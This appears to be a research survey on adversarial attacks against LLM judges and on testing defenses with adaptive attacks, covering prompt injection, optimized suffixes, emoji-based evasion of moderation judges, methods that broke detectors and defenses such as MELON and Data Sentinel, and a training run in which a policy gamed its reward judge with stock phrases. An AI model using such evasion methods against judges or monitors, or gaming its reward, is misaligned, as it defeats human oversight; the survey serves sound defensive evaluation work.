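# Testing defenses of LLM judges: adaptive attacks and agreement with human labels

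## LLM judges, the attacks on them and the defenses in use

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares texts in place of a human rater. A developer writes a prompt that sets out the task and the criteria, adds the text to be judged, and reads the verdict from the model's output. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. The practice spread quickly because human raters are slow and expensive.

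Whoever writes a text can word it to win a verdict it does not deserve from an LLM judge, a weakness that human raters share only in part. Developers have responded with a range of defenses, but testing them is harder than it looks. Many stop a fixed list of attacks but fail once somebody searches for an input that beats that particular defense, and some stop attacks largely by making the judge worse at judging.

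Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the basic operation as

$$E \leftarrow P_{\mathrm{LLM}}(x \oplus C)$$

where *x* is the text under judgment, *C* is the context (the developer's prompt and any earlier dialogue), *P* is the model and *E* is the verdict. The sign ⊕ stands for joining the two, and the trouble starts there. In practice, joining mostly means pasting. The model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's text as one run of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write, and nothing in that run forces the model to treat one part as instructions and the other as mere material.

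### What a judge returns

LLM judges give verdicts in three main forms, the first of which is a score. For example, a prompt might give the judge a news article about a port strike and a two-sentence summary, and ask it to rate the summary from 1 to 10. The summary gets the cause of the strike right but omits the settlement, and the judge returns 6. Some systems use the number the model writes. Others compute a weighted average, Σ *k·P(k)*, from the probability the model gives each possible score *k*, which can produce a fractional score such as 6.3.

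A judge can also choose between two responses. A user asks how to get red wine out of a wool sweater; response A suggests cold water and mild soap, response B suggests bleach, and the judge returns "A". Many prompts also allow a tie. The order of the responses can bias the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave judges two similar answers and then swapped them, GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65 percent of cases and Claude-v1 in under 24 percent. Careful developers run each comparison in both orders and either average the results or call a tie when they conflict.

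The third form is a yes/no verdict, often reached by checking the response against a reference answer. For example, if the question is "What is 15 percent of 80?", the reference answer is 12 and the response gives 14, the judge returns NO.

The attacker's goal depends on the form of the judge's verdict. If the judge gives a score, the attacker needs a higher one. If the judge compares two texts, the attacker's text has to beat the other one. If the judge answers yes or no, the attacker only has to change that one word.

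### Where the verdicts go

The most direct consequences are in training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a setup in which an LLM judge compares a model's responses with reference answers during training. A YES from the judge earned the model a reward of 1, and a NO earned 0. In one run, training collapsed: the model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only the stock phrases that usually introduce a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept giving these replies a YES, an error called a false acceptance. Training reinforces whatever the judge approves, so it can find and exploit the judge's mistakes without anyone intending an attack.

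Judges also supply preference labels for reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge picks the best of several responses and its picks replace human ones as training data. *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who spreads malicious text online to disrupt that process. It also covers search engines, where the owner of a web page gains if a judge ranks it first, and AI agents that choose among software tools by reading the tools' descriptions.

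An inflated score on a public leaderboard can bring a company acclaim and funding. Safety benchmarks also depend on judges. According to *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), LLM judges have become the default way to score whether a model gave a harmful answer. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) gives the example of written exams, where a student could cheat by adding a few words. Gu and colleagues also mention academic peer review.

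In moderation, attackers try to get unsafe text labeled "safe." One method puts emojis inside words, which breaks the words into unfamiliar tokens. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reports that combining this method with a particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training) cut the share of unsafe outputs that the moderation judge ShieldLM caught from 71.9 percent to 3.5 percent, but the average drop across ten judges was about 12 percent.

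### An attacker who only writes the text

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, call the threat a content-author attack. The attacker is someone entitled to submit content, such as a student answering an exam, a company with a model to rank, or a programmer whose source code contains comments. They can put anything in the submission, but they cannot change the judge's prompt or its weights (the numbers that hold what the model learned in training). They also cannot tamper with data in transit or, where the judge compares responses, read the competing ones.

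Ordinary security tools such as digital signatures and encryption do not stop these attacks. A signature proves that a submission came from its stated author and that nobody altered it in transit, and encryption keeps outsiders from reading it. In these attacks, the stated author wrote the whole submission, including the harmful part, so it passes every check. The manipulation takes effect only when the model reads the text.

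*Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) compares LLM judges with purpose-built safety classifiers as gatekeepers for an AI assistant. Its attacker can write only part of the input, such as an email, a web page or the output of a tool. Other attackers have more access than a content author and can poison a judge's training data or edit its scoring rubric. Stopping them requires securing the training pipeline rather than screening submissions.

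Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows, which makes their results hard to compare. Shi and colleagues assume that attackers know the judge's prompt, since benchmarks publish theirs, but don't know the competing responses or where their own response appears in the list. Raina and colleagues assume no access to the target judge. An attacker who can submit repeatedly and see each score can learn from the scores, so the number of tries allowed, called the query budget, matters a great deal.

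*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) separates instruction attacks from content attacks, a distinction that matters for defenses. An instruction attack contains a command to the judge, such as to drop its criteria and award full marks. Filters can look for the wording of such commands. A content attack only makes a poor answer look better than it is, without giving the judge any instructions. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), persuasive language raised judges' scores for wrong math solutions by up to 8 percent on average. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) describes a program that learns which style edits raise a judge's score without changing the meaning, using only the scores the judge returns. It is hard to say what a filter should look for in a content attack, because honest writers also polish their prose.

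### The first demonstrations

Early in 2024, Raina and colleagues searched for one short phrase that would raise an LLM judge's score for any text it followed. They built the phrase one word at a time, trying each word in a vocabulary and keeping the one that raised scores most. They ran the search on FlanT5-xl, an open model with 3 billion parameters, using only 40 summaries from a standard dataset. Four words raised that model's average rating for overall summary quality from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5. The phrases also worked on larger models not used in the search, including GPT-3.5, although less reliably on summaries than on dialogue. The attack was far less effective when the judge compared two texts instead of scoring one. A phrase built for comparisons raised the average chance of winning from 50 percent to about 51, perhaps because it has to work against whatever text it is compared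 with.

A month later Shi and colleagues published JudgeDeceiver, which attacks judges that choose between responses. The attacker can't see the rival responses, so it first generates substitutes for them. An optimizer then searches for a token sequence that makes the judge more likely to pick the attacker's response, whatever position it appears in. The search uses an open model's gradients, which indicate how changes to the input would shift the output, and penalizes sequences that look too much like gibberish. According to Al Masoud and colleagues' summary of the final results, the judge picked the attacker's response 89 to 99 percent of the time on average across four open models, compared with roughly 40 percent for the best handwritten injection.

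### Four families of defense

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) took three kinds of defense from older research on adversarial inputs: detecting the attack, removing it by rewriting the input, and training the model on examples of attacks. Developers who build on language models often use a fourth, which is to word the prompt carefully.

Prompt-based defenses take the fewest resources, since they need neither an extra model call nor access to the weights. Delimiters mark where the submission begins and ends. A "sandwich" repeats the task after the submission, so that the developer's instructions come last. Other prompts warn the judge that the submission may contain instructions and tell it to ignore them. Li and colleagues also adapt a method named StruQ, which keeps trusted instructions and untrusted text in separate fields and removes from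 the submission any markers reserved for the trusted field. All of these defenses rely on the judge following the developer's instructions over the attacker's, which is what an instruction attack tries to prevent. There is less reason to expect them to help against content attacks, since the judge still has to read the submission.

Detectors screen the submission before the judge sees it. The commonest kind measures perplexity, roughly how unnatural a language model finds a text. Raina and colleagues compute it as

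$$\mathrm{perp}(x) = -\frac{1}{|x|}\log P_\theta(x)$$

the average surprise per token under a model θ, and flag any text above a chosen threshold. The idea is that phrases found by automated search tend to be word salad. A short burst of word salad can disappear in the average of a long and otherwise normal essay, so windowed versions measure the text a few sentences at a time. An LLM detector puts the question to a language model directly: does this text try to manipulate a judge? That costs one more call per submission, but it can in principle catch a fluent command that perplexity would miss. Every detector also produces false alarms, clean inputs flagged as attacks, and a lower threshold produces more of them. JudgeDeceiver's term against gibberish shows how an attacker can plan for a perplexity filter in advance.

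Some defenses rewrite the submitted text before the judge reads it. Retokenization splits words into different tokens than usual, for instance "excel" and "lent" instead of a single token for "excellent", which breaks up attacks that depend on an exact token sequence. Paraphrasing has another model reword the whole submission. Raina and colleagues object that these changes interfere with judging, because a rewrite that keeps the meaning can still alter fluency and style, which are often what the judge has to rate. The emoji attack is another reason for caution, because it also breaks up tokens and this keeps the judge from recognizing the content.

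The last family of defenses, fine-tuning, changes the judge's weights. After their failed run, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing training set, had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each answer, which typically announces a solution without giving any of it. They labeled these fragments NO, added them to the 160,000 original examples, and trained two new judges on the mixture. The aim was to train the judges to reject such openings whatever their wording, and the fragments did not overlap with the phrases used later for testing. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, which rules it out for many commercial models. Zhao and colleagues also note that thousands of extra NO labels could make a judge output NO too readily.

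Some defenses fall outside these families. A developer can poll a committee of different models, or have the judge compare responses instead of scoring them. Raina and colleagues recommend comparisons, even though they require more computation.

A test of any of these defenses has to check both whether the defense holds and whether the judge still judges well. The first check needs an adaptive attack, one designed or searched for against the defended judge itself, because old attack texts cannot show that the defense holds. The second needs clean inputs, which nobody has altered to influence the judge, along with human labels for them and the undefended judge's verdicts on the same items. Both checks are necessary because a judge that answers NO to every submission will never approve a bad one but will also reject all the good ones.

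## What counts as an adaptive attack

An adaptive attacker looks for the change to a text that raises the defended judge's verdict most, without making the text any better in the eyes of a human reader. With *x* again standing for the text under judgment and *C* for the judge's context, the attacker tries to solve

$$\max_{x' \in A(x)} \; \mathbb{E}\left[J_D(x', C)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(x') \le H(x)$$

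Here *x* is the response its author would have submitted honestly, and *x′* is the altered version. *A(x)* is the set of alterations the attacker can make, usually any change up to some length limit. *J_D* is the value of the judge's verdict with defense *D* on. If the judge gives scores, that value is the score; otherwise it is 1 for the verdict the attacker wants and 0 for any other. A submission that a detector blocks gets the lowest value, so the attacker has to get past the detector and get a favorable verdict with the same text. 𝔼 is the average over whatever varies between runs, such as the order in which the judge sees two responses. *H* is the rating a human would give under the same criteria.

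The condition on *H* separates attacks from honest improvement. Suppose again that a summary of a news story about a port strike scores 6 because it omits the settlement. An author who adds the settlement and gets an 8 has improved the summary, but one who gets the 8 by adding a sentence praising the summary has attacked the judge.

Human raters can't score thousands of candidate texts, so experimenters approximate this condition. Li and colleagues start from deliberately poor answers that people have checked. They then subtract the change in an automatic measure of quality from any rise in the judge's score. For translations and summaries, they use BLEURT, a model that compares a text's meaning with that of a reference text. Its scores tracked human ratings closely on 200 outputs (a rank correlation of 0.87). For code, their automatic measure moved in the same direction as the human auditors'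 judgment in 44 of 53 cases where an edit had damaged the program. *Turning Bias into Bugs* instead limits the attacker to edits that preserve the meaning. That condition is looser, because a reader may reasonably prefer a clearer layout of the same content, in which case the text deserves part of its higher score.

The maximum also can't be computed, because there are far too many possible texts to try. Any actual attack gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and the rest of this section is mostly about how to tell whether that bound is useful.

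### From ciphers to image classifiers

The assumption that attackers know the defense is much older than AI. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Machine-learning researchers adopted this principle when they began to study adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system err. The classic example is a photograph with changes too small to notice that cause an image classifier to mislabel it.

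By 2018 researchers routinely tested classifiers with attacks that follow the gradient, and some new defenses seemed to withstand them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine such defenses from a leading conference and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, but the usual attacks could no longer find them. Some defenses passed each image through a cleaning step that blocked the gradient. Because cleaning changes an image only slightly, the researchers computed the gradient as if that step did nothing, but still ran it when testing each candidate image. With workarounds like this, they defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the other in part.

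Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned such lessons into general advice. They give a common measure of robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, \mathcal{D}(x,x') < \epsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\right]$$

where *L* is the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier *f* is about the true label *y*, and the attacker may move the image *x* by less than a distance ε. The objective for judges has the same shape, but distance is a poor condition for text. One added "not" can reverse an answer, while a thousand added words may leave it exactly as bad as before. A human rating is harder to obtain but closer to what matters.

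Carlini and colleagues also say that a defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. For an LLM judge, a random delimiter that the developer generates anew for each submission would probably qualify. A warning in the judge's prompt would not, because it stays the same from one submission to the next and the judge might quote it when explaining a score. They consider it a bare minimum for a defense to withstand attackers who are unaware of it, and say this in no way suggests that the defense will survive further attacks.

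*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen newer defenses, even though almost all of them had been published with adaptive tests. A common mistake in those tests was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defense. An attack is adaptive only in relation to a particular defense, so one that was adaptive in one paper can be a stock attack in the next.

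It is no longer safe to assume that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, as Tramèr and colleagues concluded. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI coding agents a library of more than 30 existing attack algorithms, a scoring script and a fixed amount of computing, and asked them to write better algorithms. It tested the results on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an LLM judge that labels messages safe or unsafe. The agents' best algorithm got the judge to label 80 percent of 40 new harmful requests safe, compared with 47.5 percent for the best existing algorithm. The agents still relied on human work, since most of their progress came from recombining and tuning known attacks, and they did much worse without the library.

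### Attacks that are easy to confuse

Papers use "adaptive" and "optimized" loosely. The table shows five ways of attacking the same system, an LLM judge that grades essays behind a perplexity filter.

| Attack | What the tester does | Where the feedback comes from | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Pastes a text from an earlier paper into every essay | Nowhere | No |
| Generic optimizer, run unchanged | Points a published search program at the system with its default settings | The whole system, through a score that suits other targets | Borderline |
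| Transferred attack | Searches on another model, then submits the winning text here | The other model | No |
| Search on the judge alone | Searches with the filter off, then turns it on for the final test | The judge without its defense | No |
| Search on judge and defense together | Searches with the filter on and counts a blocked essay as a failed try | The whole system | Yes |

A search on the judge alone is perhaps the easiest to mistake for an adaptive attack, since it targets the right judge. But if the search can use gibberish, it may find mostly gibberish, and the filter will then block nearly all of it. The tester would report a strong defense without knowing whether a fluent attack would have passed. To avoid this, a tester searching against a detector can feed the detector's output back to the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did this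 with both the warning flag and the confidence score in its study of twelve defenses.

The same researchers complain that authors who test with optimizers mostly apply a generic algorithm unchanged. Whether such a test is adequate depends on the algorithm. In *Claudini*, agents developed some of their attack algorithms on three small, unrelated models, using random strings of tokens as targets. *Claudini* then tests these algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its makers had trained to resist injected instructions. The best one made the model output the attacker's chosen word on all 50 test instructions, while the best earlier algorithm, even after tuning, reached 82 percent. Nobody had adapted the winning algorithm to this defense, although it searched for each attack text on the defended model itself.

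Transferred attacks are also useful for checking whether a defense only hides the gradient. Carlini and colleagues recommend them for this because an attack text developed on a similar undefended model doesn't depend on the defended model's gradient. If the text works on the defended model, the defense is weak, but it may fail simply because the two models differ.

### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the first level, the attacker has the model's weights and can run it privately, inspect its internal states and compute gradients. At the second level, the attacker sees only outputs and their probabilities. If a yes/no judge's probability of YES rises from 2 to 9 percent between attempts, the attacker can tell they are making progress even though the judge still answers NO. At the third level, the attacker sees only verdicts, so the judge's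 answer to both attempts is the same NO. A score from 1 to 10 reveals more than a yes/no verdict, and a judge that reports a weighted average also reveals small shifts in the probabilities behind it.

The query budget matters most when the attacker cannot copy the system. A student who submits an essay to a university's server may get only one try, but a company that wants to climb a leaderboard can run an open judge on its own machines and test as many texts as it can pay for. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defense works at all. They think a defense offers no real security if a cluster of GPUs can overcome it in 24 hours.

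An attacker's knowledge of the defense is separate from their access to the model. Someone who sees only the judge's verdicts may still have read the paper that describes the filter. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) specifies a test protocol for AI agents in which the attacker knows the policy the defense uses to allow or block actions. Li and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of attacks on LLM judges described here, but they did not test attackers who know the defense, and they list this as a limitation. Their results for defenses therefore come from attackers who did not plan around those defenses.

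A defense that withstands an attacker with full access will also withstand one with less, as Carlini and colleagues point out, but the reverse does not hold. A defense that fails against an attacker who has the weights may still be good enough for a class of students with one try each. Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in advance, and anyone claiming to have broken the defense to stay within those limits. For example, an attack that needs ten thousand tries does not refute a claim of protection against only ten tries per submission.

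### Propose, score, select, update

Most search-based attacks run in a loop, which Nasr and colleagues break into four steps. The attacker *proposes* several altered versions of the text, *scores* each by submitting it to the defended system, *selects* the most promising and *updates* the way it makes proposals. The loop repeats until a text succeeds or the budget runs out.

The methods differ mainly in how they propose new attacks and how they update on the results. A gradient attack uses the gradient to choose replacements for individual tokens. Other searches give a language model a selection of earlier attempts, with the score and the system's reply for each, and have it write new ones. Attacks based on reinforcement learning also change the weights of the model that writes the attacks. In the version that Nasr and colleagues built, this model gets five consecutive tries at an item, with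 feedback after each. It repeats this in 32 separate sessions and then learns from them. People do something similar by hand when they repeatedly reword a prompt and check the result.

Scoring is easy to get wrong. An attacker who learns only whether each attempt succeeded cannot tell which failures came closest, so the search becomes random guessing. To avoid this, Nasr and colleagues had a second language model rate failed attempts from 1 to 10 for how promising they looked. Such a substitute score must track success, but Tramèr and colleagues found many evaluations where it did not, so even a perfect optimizer could have failed to produce a working attack. This could easily happen with an LLM judge that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. An attack that maximizes the chance of the reply opening with "10" might then leave the final score unchanged. The experiments on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B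 in *Claudini* show a related problem. On the single request used for development, the best existing algorithm reached a lower loss than the agents' best algorithm (0.02 against 0.13), but the existing algorithm succeeded far less often on new requests.

An attacker can also score highly without defeating the defense. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model had to make another model output a phrase and could choose the phrase itself. It learned that repeating a string many times makes a language model likely to echo it, which produced a high score but revealed nothing about the defense. For this reason, the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand. When the target is a judge, a search may find responses that really are better, because the judge scores those higher too. Somebody then has to compare the successful texts with the originals and discard those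 that violate the condition on *H*.

### Hard cases

An attack can be adaptive without any search. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, studied systems in which a language model reports a solver's result to the user in plain words. The solver is a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. Like an LLM judge, the language model reads untrusted text and states a yes/no conclusion. The attacker plants a message in the formula or in a note beside it, aiming to make the model report the opposite of what the solver found.

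Four fixed templates achieved this 61 percent of the time across five open models and 480 trials. Huang and Deng then hardened the model's prompt by declaring formulas and notes untrusted and the solver's result authoritative, which cut the rate to 14 percent. Next they wrote two templates to counter the hardened prompt. One was written to dismiss the warning about untrusted text, and it raised the success rate to 43 percent. The other was written as if it came from a higher authority, and its success rate was only 22 percent.

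Both templates count as adaptive because they were designed against this defense. One was much stronger than the other, and a tester who had written only the weaker one would have concluded that the hardening held up fairly well. The hardening still gave some protection against the stronger template, which had worked 64 percent of the time on the undefended models.

Alibaba's commercial judging service, PAI-Judge, raises a different difficulty because outsiders cannot see its defenses. Li and colleagues first transferred five of their fixed templates and one optimizer to it, and the scores barely moved. They then ran a search on the platform itself, using a small language model to rewrite a flawed answer repeatedly, guided by the returned scores, while keeping the original errors. This did not produce a stable increase either. Finally, they appended repetitive, irrelevant text of varying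 length to the rewritten answer. The overall score then ranged from about 4 to 8 out of 10, reaching 8 at a total length of 2,000 characters. On a sister service, PAI-Judge-Plus, the score was also about 8 at 2,000 characters but fell to about 1 at two other lengths.

This was an adaptive attack even though the researchers knew nothing about the defenses, because all their feedback came from the complete system. It also meets the condition on *H*, as no human would give a flawed answer more marks for irrelevant padding. However, the evidence is thin, because it concerns a single answer and the scores jumped up and down as the length increased. When scores are this erratic, the best of many tries will look good partly by luck. Submitting the highest-scoring text several more times would show how much of the gain is real.

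The last case has no attacker. In the failed training run by Zhao and colleagues, the model in training (the policy) learned to earn its reward with stock phrases. The policy did not intend to deceive anyone, but the case still fits the definition above, which does not mention intention. Training raised the judge's verdict through responses that no human would have accepted, using the same loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating.

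Simple selection can have the same effect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines the judges that researchers use to measure how often jailbreaks succeed. These judges decide whether a chatbot's answer to a dangerous request is harmful. One popular jailbreak method, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the answer that a judge considers most likely to be harmful. With so many attempts, the judge will often mistake at least one harmless answer for a harmful one. A comparison with more than 6,000 human labels showed that a disproportionate share of Best-of-N's apparent success came from such errors, although the method was not designed to fool judges.

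We can reasonably treat a trained policy as an adaptive attack on the judge that supplied its reward. But if the reward came from the undefended judge or from another model, the policy's outputs are only a transferred attack on the defended judge. Training also usually improves some responses, so a rising reward alone does not show that the policy is exploiting the judge's errors.

### Checking that the search is strong enough

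An attack that uses a search can meet the definition of adaptive and still be weak. Li and colleagues compared eight simple attacks, most of them fixed templates, with seven optimizers on machine translation. A template that combines several known tricks worked best against all four judges. In 94.55 percent of cases, it raised the judge's score by more than any measured change in quality. When the judge had to choose between the attacked answer and a good reference answer, it failed to choose the reference 51.06 percent of the time, counting both orders of the two answers. None of the optimizers matched this template. Those that relied on gradients or a word-by-word search did worst, and after adjusting for changes in quality, their average effect on the score was negative for every judge.

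These results don't show that templates are inherently stronger than searches, because the optimizers had fixed, limited budgets and several of them searched on a different model and then transferred the result. Li and colleagues say that their figures apply to attackers with limited computing power. But a developer who had tested a defense only with these optimizers could have called it robust to "optimization-based attacks" even though a ready-made template got past it.

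Several checks can expose a weak search, most of them from work on images. The simplest is to run the search on the undefended judge. If it fails there, its failure on the defended judge is not evidence that the defense works. Carlini and colleagues also suggest removing the limits on the attacker, after which success should reach 100 percent. For a judge, this would mean dropping the condition on *H* and submitting an excellent answer. If that answer gets a poor verdict, there is probably a bug in the test, or the defense rejects everything.

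Success should also rise as the budget grows, and then level off. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether more attacks succeed; if they do, the search stopped too early. In the language-model searches of Nasr and colleagues, success mostly leveled off after 100 to 200 of the 800 permitted tries. Success can also level off because the search is stuck. Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs and expected that several independent runs would find more successful attacks.

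More access should never make an attacker less successful, because someone who has the weights can always ignore them and run the verdict-only attack. If a gradient attack does worse than one that sees only verdicts, the gradient attack is flawed. Athalye and colleagues treat this as a sign that a defense is hiding the gradient, as they do when random guessing finds attacks that a gradient search missed. With language models, it can also happen even when the defense isn't hiding the gradient. Text comes in separate tokens, so a gradient is only a rough guide to which word to swap, and Nasr and colleagues generally recommend searching in the text directly.

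Finally, the result to report is the worst case over all the attacks tried, item by item:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{a \in T}\; s_a(i)$$

where *T* is the set of attacks, *N* is the number of items, and *s_a(i)* is 1 if attack *a* succeeds on item *i* and 0 if it does not. Suppose a template works on 40 essays out of 100 and a search on 45, with 15 essays in common. The success rate of the better attack is 45 percent, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on 70 percent. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, an adaptive search was the strongest attack on four of five judges, with a success rate of up to 73.8 percent. On the fifth a simpler attack came out slightly ahead, 60.1 to 58.2 percent. With 200 items per judge, that gap is too small to say which attack is better, and the item-by-item count makes it unnecessary to decide.

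A worst-case result covers only the attacks the tester thought to try. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that a test that omits a whole technique can overstate robustness, however well it adapts within the techniques it includes. The attacker's skill also matters, and it is rising. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that a more capable AI attacker could reliably get models to follow planted instructions, including models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks. A search that was strong enough when a defense came out may be too weak a year later, even with the same number of tries.

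## Why success against fixed attacks does not carry over

Developers often report that a defense stopped 98 or 99 percent of the attacks in a benchmark, but that figure may not predict how well the defense will work in use.

1. Developers tune a defense on attacks they already know. They set a detector's threshold, word a warning or collect training examples with those attacks in view.
2. The attacker acts after the developers have finished, and can choose a text in response to the defense, or at least to the verdicts that come back.
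3. The attacker has vastly more texts to choose from than any test set contains.
4. So a low success rate on the test set does not limit the success rate of an attacker who searches.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, and a benchmark with a thousand attacks covers practically none of them. Most are gibberish, but an attacker needs only one that works.

In symbols, let *s(a)* be 1 if attack text *a* succeeds on a given item and 0 if it fails. A fixed test estimates an average over *Q*, the kinds of attack its authors collected. An attacker who searches is after the maximum over *A*, all the texts they could submit:

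$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim Q}\left[s(a)\right] \quad \text{versus} \quad \max_{a \in A} s(a)$$

The average can be close to 0 while the maximum is 1, and testing more attacks of the same kind doesn't help much. If 300 attacks all fail, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of attacks drawn from *Q* would succeed, but we learn nothing about texts outside *Q*. Even a true rate of 1 percent may be enough for an attacker. If each try had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker with 800 tries would fail every time with a probability of only about 3 in 10,000. Real tries on one item are not independent, since some items may resist every attack, but a search can also use the results of failed tries to choose later ones, unlike random drawing.

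The argument shows only that a good result on a fixed test does not rule out a successful attack. A defense could in principle stop every text in *A*. Experiments are needed to determine whether any of these texts succeed and whether anyone can find them with reasonable effort.

### Twelve defenses under search

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The study first appeared in October 2025, and the USENIX Security conference published it in 2026. The researchers attacked eight of the defenses with a language-model search and with people competing for prizes. They attacked the other four with reinforcement learning, and also used a gradient attack on one of those four.

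None of the twelve defenses was built for LLM judges. Two protect chat models against jailbreaks, and the others guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material a model reads while working for someone else. Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent handles email, chat messages and travel bookings. An attack succeeds if the agent follows the planted instructions, for example by sending an email to the attacker's address. The static test used AgentDojo's fixed attack template. The adaptive attacks ran on 80 pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal.

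Prompting defenses did little to stop the search on most models. The study tested two, the sandwich and spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. With these defenses in place, the fixed template succeeded as rarely as 1 percent of the time on one model, but the search succeeded on 95 to 100 percent of items on three of the four models tested. In the published examples, the successful texts tend to look like an administrative step that must come before the user's task, which is harder to warn a model about than a blunt order to ignore its instructions.

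Training on known attacks did no better. Meta-SecAlign, the injection-resistant model that *Claudini* also attacked, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search reached 96 percent. Reinforcement learning broke Circuit Breakers, a method that trains a model to stop when it starts to produce harmful content, on 100 percent of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark. Against StruQ, which keeps trusted and untrusted text in separate fields, the attacking model mostly learned to imitate instructions from the developer. Nasr and colleagues compare this to image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of altered images failed quickly and only training against attacks optimized during training gave meaningful robustness.

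Four of the defenses were detectors. Three (Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard) are small classifiers trained on mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks, and the fourth is Google's proprietary Model Armor. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search succeeded on 71 percent of items against PIGuard and on 90 percent or more against the others. Many successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful, so a detector that flagged them would also have to flag a lot of ordinary office correspondence.

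The last two defenses rely on a secret. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a dummy task, which is to repeat a secret key while ignoring the submitted text. If the detector repeats the key, the defense treats the text as safe. An attack using reinforcement learning found prefixes that passed this check and still made the protected model do a different task, such as labeling messages as spam when it was supposed to label their sentiment. The attack reached over 80 percent accuracy on both target tasks, about the same as on an undefended model. The prefixes worked by redefining the terms of the original task, without telling the model to abandon that task.

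MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for it must have come from the tools' output, and MELON raises an alarm. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, a search conducted without any information about this scheme succeeded on 76 percent of items. Once the attacking model had the MELON paper and code, it quickly found texts that make the agent act differently when the task is a summary, and success rose to 95 percent.

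The table gives some of the AgentDojo results. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed with no attack present. The median number of tries leaves out items where all 800 tries failed.

| Defense | Model | Utility | Fixed template | Search | Median tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Training only | Meta-SecAlign 70B | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
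| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 76% | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Spotlighting | Meta-SecAlign 70B | 68% | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 54% | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 66% | 0% | 71% | 110 |

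GPT-5 Mini was the most resistant model, and its results show most clearly why the fixed template is a poor test. The template never worked on it, with or without any of the seven add-on defenses, so those results could not help anyone choose a defense. Under search, success rates for the same eight setups ranged from 47 to 81 percent. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

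They also conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness over the undefended model, but their own figures suggest an exception. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 percent without reducing utility, and that is a large gap to attribute to chance with 80 items. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same defense changed the success rate by only one point.

PIGuard was relatively strong, but with it switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 74 percent. A detector that interrupts so many ordinary tasks will incidentally stop some attacks too, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep their small gains if they were tuned to raise a tolerable number of false alarms.

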